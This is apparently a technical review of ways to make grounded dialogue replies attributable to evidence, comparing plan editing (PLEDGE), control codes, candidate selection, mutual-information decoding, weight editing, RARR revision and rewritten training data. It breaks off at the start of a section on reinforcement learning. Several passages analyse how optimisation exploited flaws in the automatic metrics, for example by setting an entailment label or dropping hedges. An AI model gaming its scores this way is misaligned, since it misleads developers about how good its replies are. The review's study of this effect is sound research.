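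H is the probability of the text in a high-scoring plan, and L is its probability in a low-scoring plan. "Old" is the current text in that position, and "new" is the replacement to which the model assigns the highest probability in a high-scoring plan. The first bracket measures how much better the new text fits the high-scoring plans. The second term removes credit for changes that would also make a low-scoring plan more likely, such as swapping a rare word for a common one.

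Suppose the editor is considering two changes to a plan about iguanas, with invented probabilities. Changing the voice label from "personal" to "objective" raises H from 0.10 to 0.85 and lowers L from 0.65 to 0.30, so the edit score is 0.75. Changing the keyword "iguanas" to "lizards" raises H from 0.05 to 0.60 and L from 0.06 to 0.58, so the edit score is only 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03. The program therefore changes the label.

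In the original method, one edit covers a span of at most four tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes. The model can leave some of the blanks empty, so an edit can also add or delete text. Malmi and colleagues found that, on a task of joining two sentences, removing the second term from the formula reduced the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference from 12.65% to 2.14%.

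They applied only one edit per text because repeated edits somewhat lowered accuracy, whereas PLEDGE makes as many as nine. The combined automatic score rose with the number of edits and levelled off after about six. But that curve plots only the scores used to sort the training plans, so it could not have shown a decline in anything else.

### Scores and ratings before and after editing

The automatic scores are the entailment score for attribution and the DialoGPT score for specificity, each scaled from 0 to 1 between the two mock systems. Chawla and colleagues combined the scaled scores, *a* and *s*, with their harmonic mean, 2*as* / (*a* + *s*), which is low whenever either score is low.

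Three human annotators rated the replies to each of 100 test conversations. Each annotator read every system's reply to a conversation before rating them one at a time. They scored specificity on a five-point scale, where the lowest score meant that the reply was vague or ignored the user, and the highest meant that it addressed the user and suited the context. For attribution, they decided whether the evidence supported all the objective information in the reply. Opinions and remarks such as "I don't know" did not count against a reply, so this standard was looser than AIS. Pairs of annotators agreed on attribution in 85% of cases. On specificity, they were within one point of each other in 71% of cases and three or more points apart in 10%.

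Both ratings run from 0 to 1 in the table, and "combined" is the harmonic mean.

| Plan | Edits | Automatic attribution | Automatic specificity | Automatic combined | Human attribution | Human specificity | Human combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0 | 0.595 | 0.368 | 0.455 | 0.873 | 0.777 | 0.822 |
| Keywords | 9 | 0.660 | 0.376 | 0.479 | 0.867 | 0.762 | 0.811 |
| Structural | 0 | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.787 |
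| Structural | 9 | 0.802 | 0.353 | 0.490 | 0.870 | 0.719 | 0.787 |
| Full | 0 | 0.520 | 0.406 | 0.456 | 0.837 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| Full | 9 | 0.648 | 0.382 | 0.481 | 0.813 | 0.742 | 0.776 |

For structural plans after nine edits, the automatic combined score is 2 × 0.802 × 0.353 / (0.802 + 0.353) = 0.490, the highest in the table. The keyword system without edits has the lowest automatic combined score but the highest human combined score, so choosing a version by the automatic score would have meant rejecting the one people rated best.

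Structural plans are the clearest example of how a combined score can hide a trade-off between attribution and specificity. Editing raised their automatic attribution score from 0.543 to 0.802 and their human attribution rating from 0.830 to 0.870, but specificity fell on both measures. In the human ratings, the loss in specificity cancelled the gain in attribution, so the combined score stayed at 0.787. The human attribution rating had less room to rise, so the two increases are not directly comparable, but editing still closed only 24% of the gap to a perfect human rating, compared with 57% for the automatic score.

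The harmonic mean also has a weakness, because Chawla and colleagues calculated it from each system's average scores. If a system flipped a coin before every turn to decide whether to recite the evidence or ignore it completely, it would average 0.5 on both scaled scores. Its harmonic mean would then be 0.5, higher than that of any system in the table, even though every reply would score zero on one of the two measures. Calculating the harmonic mean for each reply and then averaging would give this system a score of zero.

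The published results give two values for the human specificity of the unedited keyword system, 0.777 in the comparison of edited and unedited plans and 0.770 in a later comparison with other systems. Both tables give a human attribution of 0.873 and a combined rating of 0.822. Only 0.777 is consistent with that rating, since 0.770 would give 0.818. The discrepancy is small, but it matters because editing lowered the keyword system's specificity by only 0.015, and with 0.770 the drop would have been 0.008.

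### Why the human wizards scored so low

The human wizards' combined automatic score of 0.231 is about half that of any version of PLEDGE. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 human replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia* against the evidence. The linguists found unsupported material in 62% of the replies, and 19.7% were unsupported throughout. About half of this material was personal, such as opinions, feelings and experiences. PLEDGE's annotators had instructions to excuse such remarks, but an entailment model has none.

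Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, describe an effect that may help to explain the wizards' low specificity score. DialoGPT often scored higher than people on metrics that compare a reply with several reference replies. A conversation allows many good replies, and a model that produces the likeliest one tends to land near the middle of them, while one person's reply may be further away. Likelihood scores are also higher for replies near the middle, so an editor that learns from the highest-scoring human replies learns from the wizards who stayed closest to the evidence and wrote the most predictable sentences.

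### Three edited replies

Chawla and colleagues published the intermediate plans for only one example, in which the wizard and the user have been talking about iguanas. The user asks whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts. The evidence, "iguanas can range from in length, including their tail", doesn't help, and its measurements are missing. The program began with a full plan and made the changes shown in the table below. The five labels not in the table stayed the same.

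| Edits so far | Voice | Entailed by the evidence | Words shared with the evidence | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Personal | No | Low | tail, iguanas |
| 1 | Personal | No | Medium | tail, iguanas |
| 2 | Personal | No | Medium | length, tail, iguanas |
| 3 | Objective | Yes | High | length, tail, iguanas |
| 9 | Objective | Yes | High | length, tail |

The first edit is meant to bring in more of the evidence's wording, and the second adds a keyword from the evidence. The third changes three labels at once, which is possible because they fall within four consecutive labels. By the ninth edit, the keyword "iguanas" is gone.

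Given the original plan, the model wrote "i'm not sure, but i do know that iguanas can range in length", and mentioned the tail. Given the final plan, it wrote "yes they can range in length including their tail". Neither reply is much use to someone worried about a bite, but "i'm not sure" makes it clear that the first doesn't answer the question. The user will take the "yes" in the second to mean that iguanas have teeth and that their bite hurts. Both claims are true, but the evidence supports neither, so a rater who followed AIS would fail the reply.

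The entailment model never receives the question, and without it "yes" makes no claim about teeth. The rest of the reply is closer to the evidence than before. The share of words copied from the evidence, counting only matches of two or more words, rises from 8 of 16 to 7 of 9, although the edited reply contains no new information. Chawla and colleagues also considered the unedited reply more apt, and expected the edited one to score higher on their metrics.

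In a second example, a user asks where classical music originated. The evidence is a garbled passage that mentions European art music has used staff notation since about the 11th century. With an unedited keyword plan, the model answered, "i'm not sure, but european art music has been around since the 11th century." After nine edits to the plan, the reply grew from 14 words to 40 and repeated the whole passage word for word, including an opening that introduces a list of the "major time divisions" of Western art music, although no list follows.

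Editing improved attribution here. The unedited reply misstated the evidence, which gives a date for the notation, not the music, and copying the evidence verbatim avoids that mistake. But the user now gets a long sentence about notation that answers the question indirectly at best. Editing is not the only cause of copying, since a plain T5 model with no plan gave the same reply.

The two replies in the third pair differ very little. A user complains that parenting is the hardest job in the world and badly rewarded. The original reply begins "i agree" and mentions the intricacies of raising a child. The edited reply begins with "yes" and replaces "child" with "person", a word from one of the wizard's earlier turns.

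### Where the extra points came from

Chawla and colleagues suspect that the edits exploited flaws in the metrics. They observed that edited replies tended to be shorter and blander, which they suggest may cheat the specificity score because DialoGPT assigns a higher likelihood to short, bland text.

DialoGPT could give such replies higher scores. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token can only lower it. If every word had a probability of 0.1, the nine-word iguana reply would have a log-probability of −20.7 and the 16-word version −36.8. Dividing by the number of words would remove the difference, since both would average −2.3. Blandness can also raise the score, regardless of length. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that dialogue models assign a high probability to safe replies such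 as "I don't know", which could follow almost any question. By that reasoning, though, cutting "i'm not sure" from the iguana reply would raise the score only by making the reply shorter.

Most of the gain came from attribution, not specificity. Automatic specificity fell for structural and full plans, and rose by only 0.008 for keyword plans. If only specificity had changed, the combined score for structural plans would have dropped from 0.466 to 0.428. Even for keyword plans, the rise in attribution accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. Some individual replies may well still have scored higher on specificity than they deserved.

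The claim that replies became shorter is also uncertain. Chawla and colleagues give no average lengths, and in the three pairs above, one reply shrank from 16 words to 9, one grew from 14 to 40, and one went from 14 to 13. Their BLEU scores, which compare each reply with the human one and played no part in the editing, provide some indirect evidence. All four versions of BLEU fell for all three kinds of plan. The score for single words fell most for structural plans, from 36.66 to 33.15, which is below the 35.79 for a verbatim copy of the evidence. BLEU penalises output that is shorter overall than the references, so shorter replies could explain part of the fall, but so could a different choice of words.

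A simpler explanation is that the editor can raise the attribution score almost directly by setting one structural label in the plan. That label records whether an entailment model finds that the reply follows from the evidence, and the attribution score comes from the same kind of model. Human replies with the label tend to score well, so the editor learns to set it, and the language model has learned to write replies that fit it. This would explain why automatic attribution rose by 0.259 for structural plans but by only 0.065 for keyword plans. It rose by 0.128 for full plans, which also contain the label, perhaps because nine edits had to cover the keywords too.

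Removing hedges may have added to the gain. In both the iguana and the classical music examples, the unedited reply opened with "i'm not sure, but" and the edited one did not. Evidence about iguanas can't entail that a speaker is unsure, so an entailment model may lower its score for the phrase. The annotators had instructions to ignore such phrases, so removing one would not improve their attribution ratings. Two examples are too few to show how often this happened, but anyone with the replies could find out by deleting the hedges from the unedited ones and rescoring them. If much of the gain appeared without any editing of plans, removing the hedges would explain it.

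The direction of each change also suggests that the automatic attribution score is less reliable than the automatic specificity score. Automatic attribution rose for all three kinds of plan, but human attribution rose only for structural plans. Human specificity fell for all three, and automatic specificity fell for two of them, the structural and full plans. A developer who read the two automatic scores separately would have seen those two drops, but not one who read only the combined score, which rose for all three.

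### How much weight the ratings can bear

Editing lowered human ratings of specificity by between 0.010 and 0.029, at most about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Chawla and colleagues give standard errors of about 0.02 for similar ratings in their comparison with other systems, so chance could account for any single change in the table's human ratings. Specificity fell for all three kinds of plan, but these are not three independent results because the ratings all concern the same 100 conversations. The experiment is good evidence that editing brought no large improvement that people could notice, but only weak evidence that it made the replies worse.

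The annotators rated replies only after zero edits and after nine, so two or three edits might have worked better. They also judged how sensible and interesting the replies were, but those ratings appear only in the comparison with other systems, so the effect of editing on them is unknown. In that comparison, planning brought little benefit even without editing. The unedited keyword system had a combined human rating of 0.822, compared with 0.816 for a plain T5 model without plans.

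T5-base is tiny by current standards. Chawla and colleagues saw similar trends with a larger T5 in early tests, but a current model would probably not answer a question about teeth with a remark about tails. It would be more likely to say that the source doesn't cover the question. That honest reply might still lose attribution points for the same reason as "i'm not sure", so using a better model does not fix the weakness in the metric.

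### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the plan-editing experiment on a newer model. The closest parallel is FaithDial, a dataset in which people replaced unsupported replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* with supported ones. They edited the training data instead of a plan. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) trained small models on FaithDial, and FaithDial's hallucination detector flagged only 0.3% of the models' replies.

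They then wrote 2,160 test items in which the evidence contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one item, a user whose sister is a baker in France asks where else she might work. The evidence gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany. A good reply would suggest Germany, but one model just gave the figures for both countries.

Human annotators found that FLAN-T5-base, a later relative of the T5 model in PLEDGE, properly addressed the user in 23% of cases, and in only 10% when the question depended on earlier turns. On both versions of the test, in 69% of cases the model copied or lightly reworded all of the evidence, including the irrelevant part, or reproduced only the irrelevant part. A second small model, GODEL-base, did about as badly. The automatic detector ranked the replies in the wrong order, flagging 16% of the correct answers that Ghaddar and colleagues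 had written but only 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies to the harder questions.

The effect of the training data is clearest in Llama 2 7B, which Ghaddar and colleagues tested in two versions, one trained on FaithDial and one given three worked examples in the prompt instead. Training increased the share of replies that properly addressed the user from 26% to 36% on the easier questions and from 13% to 27% on the harder ones. It also eliminated replies that answered the question but added unsupported information, which were about a third of the total without training. But the share of replies that reproduced all of the evidence rose from 12% to 32% on the easier questions, and replies that repeated only the irrelevant fact rose from none to 20%. Training towards attribution therefore helped this model overall, but it replaced one kind of failure with another that the detector doesn't flag.

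The tension between attribution and conversation also appears in larger chat models. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, which cites PLEDGE, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that they tended to copy the evidence instead of working it into a reply. With Llama 3.1 8B, a decoding method that favours words the evidence makes more likely raised an entailment score from 46.6 to 49.7, but lowered the score for coherence with the conversation from 53.4 to 50.5 and a score for using the evidence without copying it from 34.2 to 23.8.

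Their own decoding method raised entailment to 50.2 and coherence to 54.5, so attribution can improve without reducing coherence. Five annotators compared replies that the older Llama 2 7B wrote for 200 conversations, and preferred the new method to ordinary decoding for naturalness, creativity and faithfulness. Unlike the PLEDGE editor, this method does not learn from examples sorted by the evaluation scores.

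Some recent work still uses small models and reports only automatic results. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained English and Hindi dialogue models to cite their sources. An entailment-based measure found a hallucination rate of 0.0% for three FLAN-T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Pandya left human evaluation to later work, so we don't know from this figure whether the replies answer the user. In Ghaddar and colleagues' experiment, FLAN-T5-base, the smallest of the three, came within 0.3 percentage points of the same result but properly addressed at most 23% of users.

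## Other ways of steering responses, and what each costs

PLEDGE changed its replies by editing the plans behind them. A developer who wants better attribution without training on a reward can also steer the model as it writes, using control codes, candidate selection or special decoding. Other options are to alter the model's weights, revise the finished reply, or pay people to rewrite the training data. Most of the experiments below date from 2021 to 2024 and used models far smaller than today's, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size.

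### Control codes

A control code is a label added before the model's input to specify the kind of reply wanted. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) applied the method to GPT-2 and T5 in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. Their codes record whether the reply follows from the evidence, according to an entailment model, how many words it shares with the evidence (few, some or many), and whether it is in the first person. During training, a program computes the codes from each human reply, and the model learns which kind of reply goes with which code. At run time, the developer sets the codes for a reply that follows from the evidence, shares many words with it, and avoids the first person. PLEDGE's structural plans contain similar labels, but the model generates them and an editor changes them.

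Chawla and colleagues compared T5 with and without control codes. The codes raised the human attribution rating from 0.880 to 0.907, the highest of the four systems that people rated, and lowered specificity from 0.761 to 0.718, the lowest of the four. The automatic attribution score rose far more, from 0.639 to 0.862. If we treat the ratings as independent, the drop in specificity is about 1.8 standard errors and the rise in attribution about 0.9, so the evidence is stronger for the drop than for the rise.

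*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the FaithDial dataset, reports a larger loss in its human evaluation. Three people judged each of 200 replies per model. If they found a reply faithful, they also rated it from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness (whether it follows from the previous turn and tries to help) and for engagingness. All the models in the table are versions of T5.

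| Training data | Control codes | Unsupported replies | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | No | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | Yes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| FaithDial | No | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| FaithDial | Yes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |

With the FaithDial training data, the codes reduced unsupported replies by only 2.4 percentage points and lowered cooperativeness by more than a full point. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper also reports an abstractiveness score of 0.92, which is below the minimum of the scale.

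The overlap code probably explains part of the loss, because it steers the model towards the evidence's own words whether or not they suit the question. A developer could test a lower overlap setting while keeping the entailment code. A system can also set the codes separately for each reply, so it could turn them off for greetings and small talk.

### Choosing among candidates

A language model can write several replies to the same message, and a program can then pick one. Wilie, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *PICK*, did this with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and T5, usually with ten candidates per turn. Their program discards candidates with repeated words or implausibly long ones, and picks the candidate with the highest value of

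score = word overlap with the evidence + relevance to the conversation.

The overlap score is an F1 value. FED scores relevance by using DialoGPT to estimate how likely certain hand-written follow-up remarks are after the reply. If the two scores are simply added, the one that varies more between candidates has more influence, so anyone who copies the method should check how much each one varies.

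Wilie and colleagues also tried each half of the sum alone. The table gives their results for GPT-2 on topics that occurred in the training data.

| Basis for choosing | Word overlap with evidence | Replies that copy the evidence directly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 68.9% | 24.3% |
| Relevance only | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Overlap only | 81.1% | 36.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 15.5% |

Adding the relevance score more than halved copying compared with using overlap alone, and lowered overlap by less than one point. Many candidates evidently use the evidence's words without copying the whole sentence, and the relevance score helps to find them.

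Crowd workers also rated 100 replies per system for faithfulness and relevance on a scale of 1 to 4. Unlike control codes, choosing replies by both scores raised both ratings. For GPT-2, faithfulness rose from 2.26 to 2.49 and relevance from 1.48 to 1.86. For T5, relevance rose from 1.87 to 2.01, but the rise in faithfulness from 2.51 to 2.56 was not statistically significant.

The faithfulness rating measures more than attribution, because to get the top mark a reply had to convey most of the evidence as well as be mostly supported. In one example from the instructions, a reply correctly states where Elvis Presley was born and that he moved to Memphis at 13, but it gets only the second-highest mark because it omits that he moved "with his family". This scale favours long replies that stay close to the source, so part of the gain may reflect how much evidence the replies repeated.

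In some of the errors that Wilie and colleagues published, all from runs with 50 candidates, the program passed over a better reply. One user had just learned the date of the first American football match and asked who the teams were. The candidates included "The teams were Rutgers and Princeton", but the program chose a copy of the whole evidence sentence, including the date and the rules of play. When another user asked how old the footballer Thierry Henry is, the program rejected a candidate with his date of birth and chose one about his career, which doesn't answer the question. Generating more candidates can't fix this kind of error, because the good reply was already among the candidates.

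### Favouring words that depend on the evidence

Another method changes how the model picks each word. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, start from a score that compares how likely a reply is with and without the evidence:

PMI(*r*; *d* | *h*) = log P(*r* | *d*, *h*) − log P(*r* | *h*).

Here *r* is the reply, *d* is the evidence document, and *h* is the conversation so far. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between the reply and the document, given the conversation. It is positive if adding the document to the conversation makes the reply more likely.

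Unlike most of the metrics described earlier, this score takes the conversation into account, so a supported answer as short as "Yes, of course" can receive credit. On the BEGIN benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.861 for a version without the conversation and 0.795 for Q². It could still be gamed by copying long passages verbatim, because the score adds up over the words of a reply and a long copy is very likely with the document and very unlikely without it.

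To use the score in decoding, Nandwani and colleagues mix it with the ordinary log-probability of each possible next word *v*. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

(1 − α) log P(*v* | *d*, *h*) + α [log P(*v* | *d*, *h*) − log P(*v* | *h*)].

Both probabilities also depend on the words of the reply so far, which the formula omits for brevity. The expression simplifies to

log P(*v* | *d*, *h*) − α log P(*v* | *h*),

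so the method penalises words that the model would have chosen without reading the document.

Suppose the document gives a museum's opening time as ten, but the model has learned that museums tend to open at nine. "Nine" has a probability of 0.40 with or without the document, while the document raises the probability of "ten" from 0.03 to 0.30. Ordinary decoding would pick "nine". With α = 0.25, "nine" scores −0.92 + 0.23 = −0.69 and "ten" scores −1.20 + 0.88 = −0.33, so the model writes "ten".

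The formula can also favour words that are unlikely even with the document. At α = 1, a word with a probability of one in 10,000 with the document and one in a billion without it would score higher than both "nine" and "ten". Nandwani and colleagues therefore restrict the choice to the smallest set of most likely words whose combined probability reaches a limit *p*. Without this restriction, α = 1 produced strings of unrelated words. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.25, the normalised mutual-information score on FaithDial rose from 0.52 to 0.58, and ROUGE-L, their measure of relevance, stayed at 0.40. But an automatic grammar checker found errors in 10.2% of replies, up from 6.9%.

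People rated replies to 50 conversations from each of two datasets. On MultiDoc2Dial, where users ask about documents such as government web pages, the share of replies rated faithful rose from 52% to 60%, and the share rated relevant rose from 72% to 75%. On TopicalChat, which is closer to casual conversation, the share rated faithful rose from 69% to 80%, but the share rated relevant fell from 70% to 67%. Grammar ratings fell by three or four points on both datasets. With so few conversations, any one of these changes could be due to chance.

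One MultiDoc2Dial example shows where the method is most useful. A user who lost their car insurance during active military duty asks what to do. Ordinary decoding gave "Unfortunately, no relevant information is found", a reply that occurs about 1,800 times in the training data. The new method gave the correct procedure, copied almost word for word from the document. Copying does no harm here because the user needs the exact list of papers to submit.

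The method handles greetings and goodbyes poorly because no document makes "Hello!" more likely. It also computes every probability twice, which can halve the number of replies a system produces in a given time. A larger model does not seem to remove the trade-off, judging by Yang and colleagues' results with a similar method on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Editing the model's weights

In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) changed the model itself. They trained Flan-T5 on ordinary grounded conversations, then trained a copy of it further on unsupported replies. They subtracted the original model's weights from the copy's to get a difference, τ, which roughly captures what the copy learned about making things up. They then moved the original weights in the direction opposite to τ.

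Some weights matter more than others, so the method estimates an importance *f* for each one. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the training replies, which is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the model's output. The new value of each weight is

θ′ = (λ₀*f*₀θ₀ − λ₁*f*₁τ) / (λ₀*f*₀ + λ₁*f*₁),

where θ₀ is the original weight, *f*₀ is its importance for ordinary replies, *f*₁ is the importance of the difference τ for unsupported ones, and λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall strength. If *f*₁ is close to zero, the weight hardly changes. After this one-off calculation, replies cost no more to produce than before.

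On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the share of replies that an automatic detector flagged as unsupported fell from 24.3% to 18.1%, but a measure of copying rose from 12.4 to 13.5. In a model that already used control codes, flagged replies fell from 10.3% to 5.7% and copying rose from 13.9 to 16.3. To reduce the copying, Daheim and colleagues trained another copy of the model on replies that used the evidence's words without long copied passages, and also moved the weights towards that copy. By adjusting the strength of this second component, they could make replies more faithful than the original model's and less copied, according to the automatic measures.

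The human ratings are less favourable. Three graduate students in language processing judged 218 examples from *Wizard of Wikipedia* and DSTC9, a customer-service dataset whose evidence consists of short FAQ entries. Cooperativeness is scored from 1 to 3. The "reworded" columns, calculated from the published averages, give the share of replies that restated the evidence instead of largely copying it.

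| Version of Flan-T5 | *Wizard*: attributable | *Wizard*: cooperative | *Wizard*: reworded | DSTC9: attributable | DSTC9: cooperative | DSTC9: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 1.74 | 19% | 89.7% | 2.83 | 71% |
| Weight editing with second component | 75.1% | 1.62 | 25% | 94.7% | 2.41 | 49% |
| Control codes | 85.5% | 1.58 | 12% | 94.7% | 2.72 | 42% |
| Control codes and weight editing | 96.8% | 1.50 | 8% | 98.0% | 2.50 | 36% |

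On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, the second component increased rewording above the original model's level, but the gain in attribution was under three points and not statistically significant. On the customer-service data, rewording fell by 22 points, and cooperativeness was the lowest of the four versions. Daheim and colleagues suspect that their method of selecting training replies worked badly there. Many human replies in that data end with a follow-up question, which lowers the copying measure even if the rest of the reply is copied.

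Combining control codes with weight editing gave the highest attribution on both datasets, but on *Wizard of Wikipedia* the combined method reworded the evidence in only 8% of replies. Every version with higher attribution than the original was also less cooperative.

### Revising a finished reply

The methods so far produce a new reply, which may lose something that was good about the old one. An editor that works on the finished text can keep the good parts. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) does this with web search and PaLM, a large Google language model. The model writes questions about the claims in a passage, and a search program fetches evidence for each. The model then checks the passage against each piece of evidence and, if they conflict, makes the smallest change that would fix the conflict. RARR rejects edits that change too much of the text.

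Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the passage with any retrieved document. They therefore measure two things. The attribution of a revised text *y* to a set of evidence *A* is the share of its sentences that pass AIS:

Attr(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of AIS(*s*, *A*).

AIS is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. An automatic version, used for development, takes the highest entailment probability that any piece of evidence gives each sentence and averages these probabilities across sentences.

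Preservation compares the revised text *y* with the original *x*:

Pres(*x*, *y*) = intent(*x*, *y*) × max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0).

Human raters set the intent term to 1 if the revision completely keeps the original's purpose, and to 0 otherwise. Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

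One test passage names the head of an Indian pay commission and dates the commission's report to 2016, but the evidence shows it was 2015. RARR changed one character out of 131, so the edit term is 0.99. EFEC, an earlier editor, cut the passage to a single sentence about when the commission began. That sentence is fully attributable, but the raters gave it no credit for preservation.

The table gives the human evaluation results for 150 conversational answers. The third system uses the search and revision steps of Google's LaMDA dialogue model. The last row is for an editor that leaves every answer unchanged, and is calculated from the published attribution before editing.

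| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| No editing | 13.2 | 13.2 | 100 | 100 | 23.3 |

EFEC would easily rank first on attribution alone, even though it changed the purpose of about 60% of the answers. Gao and colleagues explain that EFEC was trained on single sentences, so it often summarises a passage or drops the later sentences, and one sentence is easier to support than several. They don't present the comparison as fair, because the other two editors weren't designed to preserve the original.

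Scoring the unedited text is a useful check on any metric of this kind. On a second set of 150 passages, all answers to factual questions, leaving the text unchanged would score 52.3. RARR scored modestly higher, at 57.0, while LaMDA (24.9) and EFEC (17.1) scored lower. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Persona-Grounded Dialogues via Grounded Minimal Edits*, included this baseline when they edited replies to match a description of the speaker. The unedited replies had the best overlap with human edits of any baseline (76.4), but the worst score for consistency with the description.

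The preservation formula suits long passages better than short replies. Correcting "Yes" to "No" takes three character edits in a three-character text, so a necessary correction gets a preservation score of zero. The formula also assumes the original is worth keeping. If a chatbot has invented a holiday in Spain, a good revision should replace most of the reply. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in dialogue, where many replies are acceptable, it may make sense to give up some preservation for attribution.

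They also tested whether the revised text still answered the question, by having PaLM extract a short answer from it. On the factual questions, RARR's revisions raised the accuracy of these answers by about 5%. On yes-or-no questions that needed multi-step reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 2.6% across the editors. In one case, RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. A similar test for a dialogue system would check whether the revised reply still answers the user's question.

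### Having people rewrite the training data

Dziri and colleagues made FaithDial by having trained crowd workers correct conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The workers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies, and 28.1% of the other speaker's messages to keep the conversations coherent. They had to remove unsupported claims, could not copy passages from the evidence, and had to say so when the evidence didn't answer the question. When one user asks "Do you surf?", the original wizard claims to love it, while the corrected wizard explains that it is a bot, sympathises with the user's fear of sharks and describes surfing. In a sample of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the original wizards' replies.

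As the first table under control codes shows, T5 gave less than half as many unsupported replies after training on the corrected conversations, and its faithful replies were more cooperative, more engaging and more abstractive (abstractiveness was 2.43 against 1.95). This is good evidence that editing for attribution need not make replies worse if the editors must also keep the conversation going in their own words.

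However, the quality ratings cover only the replies that raters found faithful. They therefore exclude more than half of the replies from the model trained on the original data, including any invented stories that users might have enjoyed. The gains also carried over unevenly to other datasets. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial model gave fewer unsupported replies than a model trained on TopicalChat itself (41.0% against 71.4%), but it was less cooperative (3.07 against 3.53) and less engaging (2.20 against 2.56).

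More seriously, the CHARP test set showed that small models trained on FaithDial often repeat irrelevant evidence. Ghaddar and colleagues measured how much these models use the conversation by removing parts of it at test time. For GODEL-base, keeping only the last turn lowered BLEU against the human replies from 15.5 to 14.3, and removing the whole conversation lowered it to 13.1. Yet the model got its best faithfulness scores with the whole conversation removed, when it had no access to the user's question. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 0.3% to zero, and similarity to the evidence rose from 80.5 to 82.1.

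Some errors also resemble the responses that FaithDial's workers were told to write, which admitted ignorance and then presented the evidence anyway. FLAN-T5-base did the same when it failed to connect the evidence to the conversation. It wrongly replied that it lacked the information in 3% of cases on the easier CHARP questions and in 14% on the harder ones, which depend on earlier turns.

The favourable ratings and the CHARP results are compatible because the tasks differ. In FaithDial, the evidence is usually the one sentence that a human wizard picked for that turn, so a model can do well by rewording it. In CHARP, the model has to pick out the fact that answers the question, as it would with a page of search results. Ghaddar and colleagues' main comparison is between trained and prompted models, so it doesn't show whether the rewriting caused the neglect or the original *Wizard of Wikipedia*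 data would have had the same effect. Either way, anyone who commissions rewritten data should include questions that depend on earlier turns and add irrelevant facts to the evidence.

### What speaks for each choice

| Method | What it requires | Main reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Control codes | Training on labelled replies | The developer can change the setting for each reply |
| Choosing among candidates | Several drafts per reply, from any model | Human ratings of support and relevance both rose |
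| Mutual-information decoding | Access to word probabilities, computed twice | It can replace an empty "no information" reply when the evidence has the answer |
| Weight editing | Access to the weights and examples of bad replies | It gave the highest attribution when combined with control codes, at no extra cost per reply |
| Revision | Evidence and a capable editing model | It can correct one error and leave the rest of the reply alone |
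| Rewriting by people | Trained, supervised workers | It can teach behaviour that no attribution score measures, such as admitting ignorance |

For a conversational product, choosing among candidate responses is the best place to start, as long as one of the scores depends on the conversation. A team that can access its model only through a provider's interface may be limited to this method and revision. Control codes and weight editing make more sense where users need the source's exact wording, as with refund terms or dosage instructions, because copying then does little harm.

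Before trying any of these methods, a team with an old or small model should test a stronger one. On CHARP, Ghaddar and colleagues gave two larger models, Mixtral and the ChatGPT of the time, three worked examples each instead of training them on FaithDial. Mixtral properly addressed the user in 71% of the easier cases and 64% of the harder ones, and ChatGPT did so in 66% and 56%. These shares were roughly twice those of the best model trained on FaithDial. In the easier cases, the larger models' most common fault was to answer correctly and then add something unsupported. A revision step could remove the addition, but RARR would need adjusting because it tends to keep claims it can't support.

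## Training a model on the score

Control codes, decoding formulas and revision steps limit how a reply can change, because the developer decides in advance what to adjust. Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The developer supplies a score, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well. Training can therefore raise an attribution metric in ways nobody had thought of. The recent experiments described here use long answers to single questions, not conversations. They are good evidence of what such rewards encourage, but weaker evidence of how large the problem would be in a dialogue system.

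### How a reward changes a model

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each step, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward *R*. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (*R* − μ) / σ,

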